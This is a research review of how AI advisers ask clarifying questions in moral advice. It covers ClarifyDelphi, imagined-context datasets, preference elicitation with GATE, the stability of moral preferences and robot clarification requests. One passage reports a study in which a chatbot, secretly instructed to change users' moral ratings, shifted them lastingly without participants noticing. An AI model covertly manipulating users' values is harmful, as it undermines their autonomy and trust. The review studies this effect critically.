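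The placement of questions also mattered. In another study, the system put its questions inside or after long answers, and only one participant answered them directly. Some participants had not noticed them, and one thought they were rhetorical. The researchers then moved the questions into the main conversation and showed the best answer so far beside it.

ClarifyDelphi also gives a provisional judgment with each question, so users who lose patience and stop still get an answer. But someone who has just read "it's bad" knows which way to slant their next answer to get a better judgment.

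Pranav M R and colleagues measured people's patience for questions more directly, though their task didn't involve revealing anything embarrassing. They asked 76 people to describe a photograph so that an AI system could recreate it. The system could ask up to 15 questions, and people could stop whenever they liked. They answered a median of three per image. People answered an average of 2.8 questions with the trained model and 4.9 with the untrained one, and they got better images in less time with the trained model (440 seconds against 534).

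The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers about 17 words longer, so counting turns understates the work involved. The researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough. If so, a question is more of a burden when the previous one seemed pointless, whereas Dong and colleagues assume the burden is fixed. A repeated question would then waste a turn and make the user less willing to answer the next one, even if that one were decisive.

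Answering questions takes time, and Zheng and colleagues' participants also checked recommendations less carefully afterward. They accepted more of the correct ones unchanged (76%, compared with 61% without questions), but also more of the faulty ones. A stopping rule for moral advice should therefore treat lost scrutiny as a reason to stop asking, especially when the final judgment is likely to be wrong.

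## Imagining the missing context instead of asking for it

An AI adviser can save the user time by imagining the missing context instead of asking for it. If someone mentions setting a fire, for example, it can cover more than one version of the situation by replying that this is fine at a barbecue but wrong as revenge.

Rao and colleagues built δ-Rules-of-Thumb, a large collection of such contexts, partly because, in their view, ClarifyDelphi elicits only simple contexts, one step at a time, whereas facts often matter in combination. For example, camping makes a fire more acceptable, but camping in a field of dry grass makes it less so. They also pair each context with a reason, such as that a fire in dry grass will probably burn out of control.

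The criticism is partly fair. A user can answer "Where are you?" with "at a campsite in a dry field", and ClarifyDelphi can build up a complex situation over several turns. But a user who says only "at a campsite" may get a favorable judgment before being asked about the grass. A system that imagines whole contexts is more likely to catch the combination of a campsite and dry grass.

### Building the collection

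The researchers started with 60,000 actions from Social-Chem-101. For each one, GPT-3 wrote contexts that would make the action more ethical and contexts that would make it less ethical. Many of these contexts were poor, and in a later test human raters agreed that GPT-3's contexts had the intended effect only 56% of the time. To filter them, the researchers had crowdworkers rate a sample and used the ratings to train a critic, a model that predicts whether people would accept a context. The critic cut GPT-3's 212,000 contexts to 85,000, which the researchers used to train a much smaller "student" model to write its own.

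The student then wrote ten contexts in each direction for a new set of actions. The critic removed the weak ones, and a second filter removed repeats, meaning contexts that entail each other. "At a barbecue" and "at a cookout" entail each other, so only one would stay. "While camping" and "while camping in a field of dry grass" would both stay, because camping doesn't imply dry grass. The researchers retrained the student on the remaining contexts, then repeated the cycle with the improved student.

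The student wrote more valid and distinct contexts when it was trained on a variety of them. When it wrote ten contexts, an average of 5.1 were both valid and distinct, compared with 2.5 for a version trained on only the best context in each direction.

The finished collection has 115,000 actions and 578,000 contexts, or about five per action. Human raters judged 85.9% of a sample of 1,000 contexts valid, meaning that the context made the action more or less acceptable, as intended. About four-fifths of the valid contexts changed the action's acceptability significantly, and the rest only slightly.

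### How far to trust the imagined contexts

About one in seven contexts therefore fails, and the raters often disagreed about which ones. All three chose the same label for only 57% of contexts.

Rao and colleagues describe three kinds of error in the final student's output. Some contexts are trivial, such as staying up all night "while in a relationship". Others are far-fetched, such as a chess team of people convicted of serious crimes. Others have the opposite of the intended effect. When the researchers requested a context that would make offering people money less acceptable, the student generated one in which the recipient was financially vulnerable, which most people would think makes the offer kinder.

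The student's reported advantage over larger models is less certain than it looks because the critic that scored its contexts also selected the ones it trained on. The critic accepted 86% of the final student's contexts and 77% of GPT-4's, but human raters accepted only 71% of the student's. On GPT-3's contexts, the critic and the raters had nearly agreed (53% and 56%). The critic seems to overrate contexts from a model trained on its selections, much as Delphi overrated the questions that ClarifyDelphi selected by divergence.

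Imagined contexts can also be stereotypes. The researchers had the student model write contexts that would make "not having freedom of speech" less acceptable in various countries. For Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, it wrote "in a workplace setting". For Thailand, Korea and Russia, it referred to a history of human rights abuses. A user in Seoul worried about a rule at work would get a context about the wrong problem. If the system had asked, the user could have explained the real one in a sentence.

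### Learning from people which contexts matter

The critic learned from ratings of single contexts, whereas Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, started from people's verdicts on whole situations and inferred the contexts that explain them. They wrote 50 short scenarios for each of six acts: euthanasia, killing to protect someone, stealing, illegal protest, lying to support someone and lying out of self-interest. The 101 participants, mostly French and Spanish, responded with "blame", "neutral" or "support", and each scenario got about 17 verdicts.

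For each act, the COMETH system groups scenarios that received a similar spread of verdicts. A language model then lists concrete features that the scenarios in a group share, such as the patient's explicit consent to euthanasia, and COMETH learns how much weight to give each feature. To judge another scenario, COMETH checks which features are present, picks the best-fitting group and returns that group's most common verdict.

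COMETH matched the majority verdict about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% when the same language models judged the scenarios directly. The real gap is probably smaller, because the 30% appears to count unusable replies as wrong. Llama 8B, one of the three models, failed to give a usable verdict in 20–55% of cases, depending on the prompt. Qwen 80B always gave a usable verdict, and it scored 44–46% on its own and 57–63% as part of COMETH.

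Even for Qwen, the benefit depended on the act. Agreement with the majority rose from 30–36% to 76–82% on stealing, and from 10–24% to 62–76% on euthanasia. But it fell on illegal protest and on both kinds of lying, from 56–60% to 30–40% in the case of lying to support someone. COMETH had also learned from people's verdicts on the same six acts, which gave it an advantage over the models judging directly.

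The learned weights could still help an adviser choose a question. If explicit consent counts heavily towards support for euthanasia, the adviser should ask what the patient wanted. The weights come from people's own verdicts, whereas ClarifyDelphi's reward depends on Delphi's verdicts. Extending this method to everyday advice would take a new survey for every kind of act.

A published example shows why the adviser would still have to ask. The scenario is "A farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night." The language model recorded the features "rural barn" and "late at night", which are in the text, but also "armed attacker". "Armed attacker" may loosely describe the farmer. If it describes the stranger, the model added a fact that the scenario doesn't mention and that would do the most to excuse the shooting.

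### When a model answers its own questions

Some prompting methods have the model answer its own clarifying questions instead of putting them to the user. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) tested one called Thought Experiment, which has five steps. The model asks questions about aspects of the situation such as intent, harm and consent, and then answers them. It then writes three summaries of what is at stake, chooses the best one and gives a verdict based on it.

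The researchers compared ten prompting methods on four models from 2025. The table shows how often the models' verdicts matched the datasets' labels when the researchers asked directly for a judgment and when they used Thought Experiment. In ETHICS, the models label short situations as acceptable or unacceptable. Scruples uses posts from r/AmItheAsshole and has five possible verdicts.

| Model | ETHICS, direct | ETHICS, Thought Experiment | Scruples, direct | Scruples, Thought Experiment |
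|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 90% | 50% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 82% | 55% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 72% | 35% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88% | 85% | 49% | 39% |

Thought Experiment did worse in every case, and on ETHICS it used roughly 50 to 120 times as many tokens. One of the five verdicts in Scruples is "info", which a model could have chosen when a decisive fact was missing.

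The method also handled small changes to a situation poorly. Lighting a cigarette while getting into a taxi is rude, but lighting one while getting out is fine. In a published example, Thought Experiment got the second version wrong, while a short prompt that cast the model as an ordinary reasonable adult got it right. Self-questioning might cause this kind of error. If one of its questions is who the smoke could harm, the model can always name someone, and by the fifth step it may treat that guess as part of the story.

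The study can't confirm that explanation. Another long method, in which the model criticizes and revises its own verdict, did about as badly without imagining any new facts, so the extra steps may be the problem. Thomas and colleagues also tried only one version of each method, and tested the long ones on 50–100 ETHICS situations per model, compared with 850–1,700 for the short ones. Thought Experiment still did significantly worse than several shorter prompts on the same situations. Better wording might help, but it wouldn't give the model the missing facts.

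### Naming the unknowns, then deciding anyway

In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) have the model state what it doesn't know. They prompt it to write a story in five parts: who is deciding, who else is affected, what each option would lead to, what remains uncertain, and a decision.

Narration-of-Thought was tested on four models with 100 everyday dilemmas. When the prompt only told the models to think step by step, 50–72% of replies recommended an action without mentioning any uncertainty. Narration-of-Thought cut this to 1–24%. It also cut the share of replies that named at most one affected party from 15–31% to about 1% or less.

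A longer ordinary prompt achieved much of the same improvement. It told the models to explore several perspectives and state their uncertainty, and only 0–14% of the replies then mentioned no uncertainty. With a similar limit on length, Narration-of-Thought still named more affected parties on three of the four models, but it led clearly in stated uncertainties on only two. The baseline results also changed when Cooper and Velásquez reran the step-by-step prompt on one model a day later, with fewer dilemmas. Neither failure appeared, and they suspect that the provider had updated the model.

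Other AI models did the counting, and a high count doesn't mean the advice is good. In one dilemma, a key member of a project team falls seriously ill. The step-by-step reply listed only the team member as affected. The Narration-of-Thought reply named her Maya and also listed the rest of the team, the customers, a compliance interest and a sponsor whose credibility was at stake. Customers are a safe guess, but the sponsor may not exist. Nobody checked whether the stated unknowns were the ones that mattered, or whether the decisions were better.

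An automatically revised version of the prompt comes very close to producing a clarification question. It instructs the model to point out any uncertainty "where resolving it would flip the recommended action", but then to commit to a recommendation anyway. Clarification questions should be about this kind of uncertainty, and the user may well be able to resolve it. Changing the instruction to commit to "ask the user about it" would turn the method into a way of choosing questions.

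### Turning opposed contexts into one question

An AI system can imagine facts that would change a verdict, but it can't learn which of them are true that way. For example, reasoning about fires can't establish whether this user is at a barbecue. A list of imagined contexts also doesn't show how likely each one is. δ-Rules-of-Thumb is especially unsuited to estimating likelihood because its filter removes repeats, so a common context and a rare one can each appear once.

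The list is still a good starting point for a question. The adviser takes one context that makes the act more acceptable and one that makes it less acceptable, then looks for a single question to which both are possible answers. ClarifyDelphi's answer simulator does the reverse, starting with a question and producing two opposed answers. The contexts below are from Rao and colleagues, and the questions are illustrations.

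| Act | More acceptable if | Less acceptable if | Question for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a fire | you are at a barbecue | you are in a field of dry grass | Where are you setting it? |
| Flaking out on someone | they have been harming themselves or others | they are a close friend who needs your support | What was going on with them at the time? |
| Letting your mom borrow your car | she can't afford a car and has a job interview | she has been drinking | No single question fits well |

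The question about flaking out is open-ended, so its wording doesn't reveal which answer would excuse the user. It can also bring out facts that neither context mentions, such as that the other person had already canceled.

One context for the car is about why the mother needs it, and the other is about whether she is fit to drive. Asking "What does she need it for?" would probably reveal the interview but not the drinking. An adviser could ask two questions, or look for two contexts that differ on a single point, such as whether the mother is sober.

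Before asking anything, the adviser should check that the contexts it has imagined are plausible and lead to different verdicts. If every realistic context for an act leads to the same verdict, as with an attempted poisoning, it can answer without asking. Rao and colleagues left such extreme acts out of their study.

Sometimes the adviser can give a conditional answer, such as "Lighting a fire is fine at a barbecue, but not near dry grass." This suits a user who doesn't want to reveal the details. If the answer includes reasons, the user can also apply them to cases it doesn't mention, such as a fire beside a pile of dry leaves. But a conditional answer also tells users which circumstances would justify what they did, and leaves them to decide whether those circumstances apply. That is fairly safe for fires, because most people can recognize dry grass, but riskier for someone who has let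 a friend down and would like to believe that the friend deserved it.

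## Asking about the user's own moral standards

Knowing all the facts may not be enough to advise someone by their own standards. Two people who each took a loaf of bread to feed their families may disagree about whether need excuses theft, so an AI system has to ask what the user thinks.

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) developed generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model asks someone questions, then uses the answers to predict that person's judgments of new cases. They tested it on three subjects: which online articles a person would like to read, which strings of text look like valid email addresses, and when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

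ClarifyDelphi asks for missing facts about a situation that Delphi will judge. In GATE's bread experiment, the user is the judge. The test cases already contain the facts, so the questions are instead about the user's moral standards.

### Three ways to ask about stealing bread

Li and colleagues had GPT-4 ask three kinds of question. The examples below come from their published conversations, with the answers paraphrased.

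| Kind of question | What GPT-4 asked about | What a participant answered |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Stealing from a large corporation to feed your family | Probably fine, but not if the aim is to get back at the corporation |
| Yes/no | Stealing when you could afford the bread but the store is closed | No, because you would damage the store |
| Open-ended | How extreme hunger or poverty affects the ethics of stealing bread | Stealing is wrong, but stealing bread to survive isn't immoral |

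An invented case is concrete and may raise something the user has never considered. A yes/no question can cover a broader principle and is still easy to answer. An open-ended question can draw out the most information, but it may be too vague or too hard to answer well. Users could write as much as they liked in every format, and the reason about damage to the store gives the model more information than the "no".

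A yes/no question can reveal which answer would excuse the act, but that risk matters less here than in δ-Clarify because the participants had not stolen bread themselves. It would matter more if an adviser asked someone who had just confessed to a theft whether need excuses stealing. Asking about standards before hearing the details might reduce the problem, but most people who want advice describe their situation first.

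### Trading effort against accuracy

Li and colleagues treat good questioning as a trade-off between the user's effort and the errors in the resulting predictions. The aim is to minimize the average, over users, of:

α × C(s) + β × A(f, f̂(s))

Here s is everything the user has told the system, and C(s) is the effort the user spent providing it, such as the time taken or the number of words typed. The user's real judgments are f, the model's predictions from s are f̂(s), and A measures how far apart the two are. The weights α and β set how much effort and error count.

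With invented numbers, suppose that each minute of the user's time costs 1 point and each percentage point of wrong predictions also costs 1.

| Method | Minutes | Wrong predictions | Total cost | Total if time counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement | 4 | 30% | 34 | 38 |
| Yes/no questions | 3 | 28% | 31 | 34 |
| Open-ended questions | 5 | 25% | 30 | 35 |

Open-ended questions are best for a patient user, and yes/no questions are best for one in a hurry. The formula also implies that a system should leave some of the user's standards unknown when learning them would take too long.

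GATE chooses a question by prompting GPT-4, without calculating any of this. It instructs the model to write the most informative question it can, keep it short, and cover something earlier questions haven't. In the experiment, the researchers gave every method up to five minutes and compared the predictions, then asked people separately how demanding the task had been.

### What the bread experiment found

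The researchers recruited 388 people for the three subjects, 121 of them for the questions about stealing bread. About 30 people answered each kind of question, and another 30 wrote down when they thought stealing bread was moral. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted those judgments from what each person had told it. The conference version of *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that there were 28 cases, which the researchers wrote to reflect a range of moral outlooks, including utilitarianism, virtue ethics and concern for animals.

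GPT-4 estimated the probability that the person would answer "yes" to each case. If it gave 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person answered "yes" and 0.2 when the person answered "no". The researchers tracked how much this score improved with each minute of questioning and measured the area under the resulting curve. If two methods end up equally accurate, the one that improved faster has the larger area.

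For the bread cases, all three kinds of question led to significantly better predictions than GPT-4 made with no information about the person, but none did significantly better than the written statement. In the 2023 preprint, Li and colleagues report that yes/no questions did better than written statements on all three subjects, though they had too few participants to establish this for bread. In the conference version, they emphasize open-ended questions, which beat written statements on the other two subjects and matched them on bread. The experiment therefore doesn't settle which kind of question is best for learning someone's moral standards, or whether questions work better than asking for a paragraph.

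The stronger argument for asking questions is about effort. Across the three topics, people found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a statement, and often less so, particularly when the questions were yes/no or about invented cases. The questions also raised considerations that people hadn't thought of, more so for bread and email addresses than for articles. People who wrote a statement tended to overestimate how much it covered. For bread, they rated its coverage at 5.4 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 4.8 afterward.

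A stated rule can also conflict with the same person's later judgments. One participant in the email experiment wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Similarly, someone who writes that stealing is always wrong may make an exception after reading about a starving child. This is a good reason to ask about cases as well as principles.

Part of GPT-4's success may come from participants trying to be consistent with what they had told the system, which they could look back at while judging the test cases. The researchers told them to follow their intuition if it conflicted with their earlier answers, but could not check whether they did. The participants were also all English speakers in the United States, and Li and colleagues call the bread task "very simplistic". Someone's views on when stealing a loaf is excusable are little help in predicting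 how they would weigh a promise to a supervisor against an evening with their children.

### Moral preferences that change

GATE assumes that the user's moral standards stay the same long enough for the system to learn them. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) question this assumption for active learning, a related technique. An active learning system uses the answers so far to choose the next question expected to be most informative, which usually takes fewer questions than choosing at random.

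Their main example is deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney. One patient might have three elderly dependents and have waited five years, while the other has no dependents, has waited one year and could work longer hours. The system assumes that the person answering gives each feature a weight and prefers the patient with the higher total:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here x₁ to x_d are the patient's features, such as years of waiting, and w₁ to w_d are the weights the system is learning.

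Keswani and colleagues argue that efficient questioning depends on three assumptions: the person's preferences are stable and unaffected by question order, the system has the right kind of model of how the person decides, and the answers contain little random variation. Research in moral psychology gives reasons to doubt all three.

To test what happens when the assumptions fail, the researchers simulated people who answered up to 50 comparisons. They compared random questions with two active methods. One asks about the pair of patients that its current model separates least clearly. The other, a Bayesian method, tracks many plausible sets of weights and asks the question whose answer should narrow them down most.

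| What goes wrong | Do active methods still beat random questions? |
|---|---|
| The person's weights change partway through, with 5 features | The Bayesian method often does, after a delay |
| The weights change after 20 or 30 answers, with 10 features | Often not, and they can do worse |
| The person uses if-then rules instead of weights | Barely, or not at all |
| The person considers features the system doesn't know about | By less and less as more features are missing |
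| Individual answers contain random errors | The Bayesian method does |
| The weights vary randomly from one answer to the next | Hardly ever |

Active methods recover slowly when a user changes their mind because they choose each question based on earlier answers. Suppose a user first treats hunger as the only excuse for stealing bread. The system then asks how hungry the person must be, whether children count and whether a skipped meal is enough. If the user meanwhile decides that it matters more whether the shop owner is also poor, those questions were about the wrong thing. Random questions would have wasted some effort from the start, but they wouldn't have concentrated on hunger.

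These results come from simulated people with simple decision rules, so they show what could go wrong but not how often. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured instability in real people. Two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, asked the same questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of presentation. On controversial cases, people departed from their own usual choice about 10–18% of the time on average. On the uncontroversial cases in the second study, they did so at most 1% of the time.

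People departed from their usual choice 10–18% of the time, which is a higher rate than it sounds. The measure counts whichever choice a person makes more often as the usual one, so even someone who flipped a coin every time would depart from it only about 40% of the time. People were also less consistent on cases they found difficult, which are the ones they are most likely to want advice about.

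Users don't always give the same answer to the same case, which limits how accurately any system can predict their answers. Suppose a user gives their usual answer to a hard case 86% of the time, about the rate for controversial cases in the second study, and each answer is independent of the others. A system that knew the usual answer would still predict the next one correctly only 86% of the time. A system that asked once and assumed the user would repeat the answer would be right 76% of the time (0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14).

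### Choosing questions when answers may change

The objection applies only partly to GATE. A user who answers in ordinary language can mention a consideration the system hadn't raised, and using GPT-4 doesn't require assuming that people add up weighted features. This makes the second assumption less of a problem, especially with open-ended questions, but the other two are still problems. GATE participants judged the test cases right after answering the questions, so the experiment couldn't show whether their standards would have been different a week later.

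The bread experiment also compared GATE only with a written statement and with no information, not with a fixed list of questions, so it can't show whether adapting the questions to each person's answers helped. Keswani and colleagues suggest comparing active methods with a set of questions that proved informative about earlier participants. Ten well-chosen bread questions, the same for everyone, might do about as well as GPT-4's and would be less likely to focus too much on a passing remark.

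They also suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving recent ones more weight if the designer knows in advance that early answers are unreliable. An adviser with time for only a few questions can't easily discard any answers. It could instead start with an open-ended question about what matters to the user, then use cases to test the answer. This also fits earlier research, cited by Keswani and colleagues, that people's values are generally more stable than the way they apply them.

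When a borderline case would decide the advice, it may be worth asking about it twice in different words. With the same 86% figure, two independent answers would agree about 76% of the time, and an answer given both times would be the user's usual one about 97% of the time. If the two answers differ, the user is undecided, and the adviser should tell them so instead of picking one. The benefit would be smaller in a real conversation, because people remember what they just said and their answers aren't independent.

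GATE's test would be a better check on stability if it came after a delay, as in *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025). That study built moral profiles of people from a role-playing game. A few days later, the players answered ten yes/no questions about privacy, such as whether they would scan a QR code on a flyer for a 50% discount, and the researchers compared the answers with a language model's predictions.

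Simulated users are a poor substitute for tests with people. Li and colleagues gave language models personas, such as a follower of Kant's ethics, and had them answer GATE's questions. The methods that worked best on these simulated users also tended to work best on people for the tasks about articles and email addresses, but not for the moral question about stealing bread. This limits what later systems such as *TO-GATE* (2025) can show about moral standards. TO-GATE trains a model to avoid ineffective questions, but it uses conversations that GPT-4 generated.

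### Questions that help people work out what they think

Some people don't yet have a moral standard to report. A question can be useful to them because of what they realize while answering it, even if their answer gives the system little information.

GATE's formula does not reward questions that help users examine their own moral standards. Suppose a user has told the system that stealing is always wrong, but also that a starving child may take bread. Asking "Would a starving adult be allowed to take it too?" helps the system predict the user's judgment in the next case. Asking "What makes the child's theft different?" invites the user to notice the conflict and decide which belief to keep. The user may then understand the problem better, but might also become less certain and so harder to predict, which counts as a failure under the formula.

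One question can serve both purposes, as in the system tested in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025). The user first comments on a varied set of examples. A language model then guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others, and the user explains why each does or doesn't matter. Next, the system asks about the example where it is least sure of the user's judgment. Finally, a model reads the whole conversation and predicts the user's verdicts on new examples.

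In the first study, 21 people judged whether a character picking apples in a simple computer world was treating the others respectfully. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The researchers compared their system with a version that collected examples and explanations without the reflective discussion. They also trained small neural networks on 30 of each person's verdicts.

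| Method | Respect | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| With reflective discussion | 68% | 65% |
| Without reflective discussion | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's verdicts | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's verdicts | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect give equal weight to "respectful" and "disrespectful" verdicts, so guessing would score about 50%. The discussion helped in both studies, though the second was very small and its result was only borderline significant.

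Individual standards mattered more for judging respect than for judging the car. People had such different ideas of respect that the network trained on everyone's verdicts did no better than guessing. One person considered only whether the character stayed in its own part of the orchard, while three others each used seven features. People agreed more about the car, and the shared network did well. Asking about someone's own standards is therefore most useful where people disagree, since an adviser can often save the user's time by relying on the common view when people mostly agree.

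The discussion also influenced the standards it was meant to discover. Several participants broadened their idea of respect after the system suggested features they hadn't considered. This could explain part of the improvement in the first study, since the conversation recorded the new considerations and the simpler version had no access to them. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because the discussion still seemed to help in the car study, where only one of the nine people revised their approach enough to go back over the examples.

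An adviser that wants to know a user's existing standards should ask about them before suggesting anything. It can then raise a new consideration and ask the user again. If the answer changes, the new consideration made a difference, and the user can decide whether the second answer is better or just the result of a persuasive example.

### Testing personas for a moral assistant

Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, make reflection the main purpose of asking. The title refers to Socrates, who compared himself to a midwife because he helped people bring out their own ideas. Wu and colleagues argue that an AI system should help users develop their moral thinking instead of deciding for them. They also want it to practice "constructive divergence", which means offering a different view when the user seems biased.

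Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were each given four personas. The Socratic persona asks probing questions and refuses to give direct answers. The guardian angel offers emotional support, the rational counselor analyzes downsides and principles, and the virtue exemplar combines all three approaches. Each persona responded to six dilemmas, such as whether to risk losing a job by reporting fraud at work, or whether to keep secret a friend's confession to a serious crime.

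Raters scored the replies from 1 to 7 on six qualities: support for the user's autonomy, help with reasoning, recognition of emotions, neutrality about values, constructive challenge and building a relationship. The final score multiplies a persona's average by a measure of balance:

final score = average × (1 − spread / average)

The spread is the standard deviation of the six scores. The formula simplifies to the average minus the spread, so each point of spread lowers the result by one point.

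| Persona | Average | Spread | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue exemplar | 5.64 | 0.28 | 5.36 |
| Guardian angel | 5.92 | 1.05 | 4.86 |
| Socratic | 5.95 | 1.35 | 4.60 |
| Rational counselor | 4.02 | 0.90 | 3.13 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the virtue exemplar is best overall, but that ranking depends on the penalty for uneven scores. By the plain average, the Socratic persona comes first and the virtue exemplar third. A user who wants help thinking through a decision might reasonably prefer an assistant that is excellent at asking questions but mediocre at comforting people.

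The test is also unsuitable for judging questions, because no real users took part. After each model's first reply, the researchers sent a standard objection, such as that the user felt too terrible to decide, and then asked what the model would choose in the user's place. These messages didn't answer the Socratic persona's questions, and the researchers didn't measure whether the questions made anyone reflect. The scores measure how helpful the replies looked to the raters, and the lead researcher alone rated most of them.

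Their recommendation that the assistant stop challenging users who seem at risk of harming themselves, and direct them to help instead, is sensible even without this evidence. "What premises underlie that conclusion?" is a fair question to ask someone deciding whether to report fraud, but not someone in despair.

### When questioning becomes persuasion

Constructive divergence raises the question of how easily a chatbot can change someone's moral views. Li and colleagues found no sign that GATE changed them. People who had answered its questions accepted about the same share of thefts, case by case, as people who had only written a statement. This is reassuring about the group as a whole, but individual changes in opposite directions would cancel out, and the researchers couldn't detect them because they didn't record anyone's verdicts before the questions.

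The result can be very different when the chatbot is set up to persuade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and others with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics.

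When the first chatbot argued for a stricter view, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale, and to 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, they fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them.

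The chatbot always pushed low ratings up and high ratings down. Extreme ratings also tend to move toward the middle when people answer a second time, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. The sample was small and young, but the study gives good reason to check whether an adviser's questions change the views they are supposed to reveal. GATE's researchers could ask each person to judge a few bread cases before the questions and again two weeks later. A comparison group that answers no questions would show how much people's verdicts change on their own.

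## When a robot's question makes a wrong act seem acceptable

A question can also shift someone's moral view without being designed to persuade. Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams, of the Colorado School of Mines, have studied this effect in robots since 2018. Their paper *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) gives the example of a person who tells a robot to punch "the student" when there are two students, Alice and Bob. The robot asks which one, the person says Alice, and the robot refuses because its rules forbid punching her. The robot would never have punched either student, but its question makes it look willing to punch one of them, and its refusal applies only to Alice.

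The cause is the order in which such robots process a command. When a phrase could refer to two things, they immediately ask which one the person means, and they wait for the answer before checking whether the action is allowed. This works well for commands like "bring me the cup", which the designers had in mind.

### The computer experiments

*A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues* (Williams, Jackson and Lockshin, 2018) reports the first study, in which 47 people imagined a robot with some basic ethical training and two computers in front of it, described as important laboratory equipment. Participants rated three things from 1 to 7, then imagined telling the robot "Destroy the computer" and hearing it ask whether they meant the one on the left or the right. Then they rated the same three things again.

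| What participants rated | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Whether destroying a computer is permissible | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Whether the robot would think it permissible | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Whether the robot would comply | 4.1 | 5.2 |

Even afterwards, average ratings were slightly below the scale's midpoint of 4, on the impermissible side. But all three rises had Bayes factors above 1,000, meaning the data fit a rise over 1,000 times better than no rise. Researchers usually treat anything above 100 as decisive. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence, however, so these values don't show that the rises were large.

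This study had no control group, so the ratings might have risen just because people answered the same questions twice. In *Robot*, Jackson and Williams (2018) therefore repeated the experiment with 60 new people. About half of them read a harmless version in which the command was to inspect the computer. Ratings rose more in the group that read "destroy". The Bayes factor was about 9,400 for what people thought the robot believed and 107 for their own view.

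Jackson and Williams (2019) ran a more realistic test in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, showing 58 people videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 meters tall. In one group's video, a man in a laboratory told Pepper to inspect the computer, and in the other group's he told it to knock the computer over. Both times, Pepper asked which computer he meant. Both ratings rose by about one standard deviation more in the "knock over" group. That is a large effect, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.6. The results closely matched those of the written version, even though participants were now watching someone else talk to the robot, so bystanders may be as easily influenced as the person giving the command.

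Jackson and Williams acknowledge that these experiments have a weakness, because the two groups heard different commands as well as different questions. When someone who works in a laboratory asks a robot to knock over a computer, viewers may assume there is a good reason, whatever the robot replies. In the later thesis *Agency and Influence*, Jackson (2022) suggests taking the first ratings after the command and before the robot's question, which would separate the effect of the command from the effect of the question.

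Participants may have come to think that damaging important equipment is more acceptable, or they may have decided that these computers weren't important. In the second case, they had imagined a weakener, and their view of damaging important equipment may not have changed. The researchers raise both possibilities but did not ask participants for their reasons. They measured only ratings given minutes later, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts or changes what people do. No independent group appears to have published a replication or a null result.

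### Checking every reading before asking

Jackson and Williams's remedy is to have the robot do its moral reasoning first. They built it into DIARC, a robot control system that could already ask clarification questions and check actions against rules. When a command is ambiguous, the robot now does the following:

1. It lists the possible readings of the command, one for each object or person that the phrase could refer to.
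2. For each reading, it makes a temporary copy of its model of the world and looks for a series of actions that would carry out the command.
3. It rejects a reading that requires a forbidden action, leads to a forbidden state or is beyond its abilities, and records the reason.
4. It chooses a reply according to how many readings are left.

The researchers showed this with a simulated robot, two notebooks and two vases. The rules forbade destroying anything or picking up the fragile vase.

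| Command | Readings left | The robot's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Get the notebook | Both | Asks whether the person means the green one or the red one |
| Get the vase | Only the plastic vase | States that it assumes the plastic vase, explains why it can't get the fragile one, and starts |
| Destroy the notebook | None | Explains that it can't destroy either notebook, and why |

The robot's questions never mention an option it would refuse. If three notebooks were in view and the rules forbade touching one, the robot would ask only about the other two.

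When only one permissible reading is left, the robot acts on it without asking. This saves time for people who mean well, and a wrong guess can't break the rules because the robot has already checked that the action is allowed. But the person may have meant something else, such as a third vase that the robot can't see. Jackson and Williams suggest that the robot ask for confirmation when such a mistake would be serious. They also note that the method works poorly for a command like "Take the thing to the place", which could have thousands of readings, and that if only one reading is permissible and dozens are forbidden, the person probably didn't mean the permissible one.

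### The cash box test

To test the remedy, the researchers showed 80 people one of two videos. In both, a man alone in an office decides he deserves a bonus and tells Pepper to steal the cash box. In one video, the robot asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it replies that it can't steal either box because stealing is forbidden. The researchers used scripted videos because it would have been unethical to make participants give a robot an order they thought immoral.

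| Prediction about the robot that refuses | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| It seems more intelligent | 798 |
| Its reply seems more appropriate | 7,691 |
| People think that it considers the theft less permissible | 12,924 |
| People themselves consider the theft less permissible | 18.7 |

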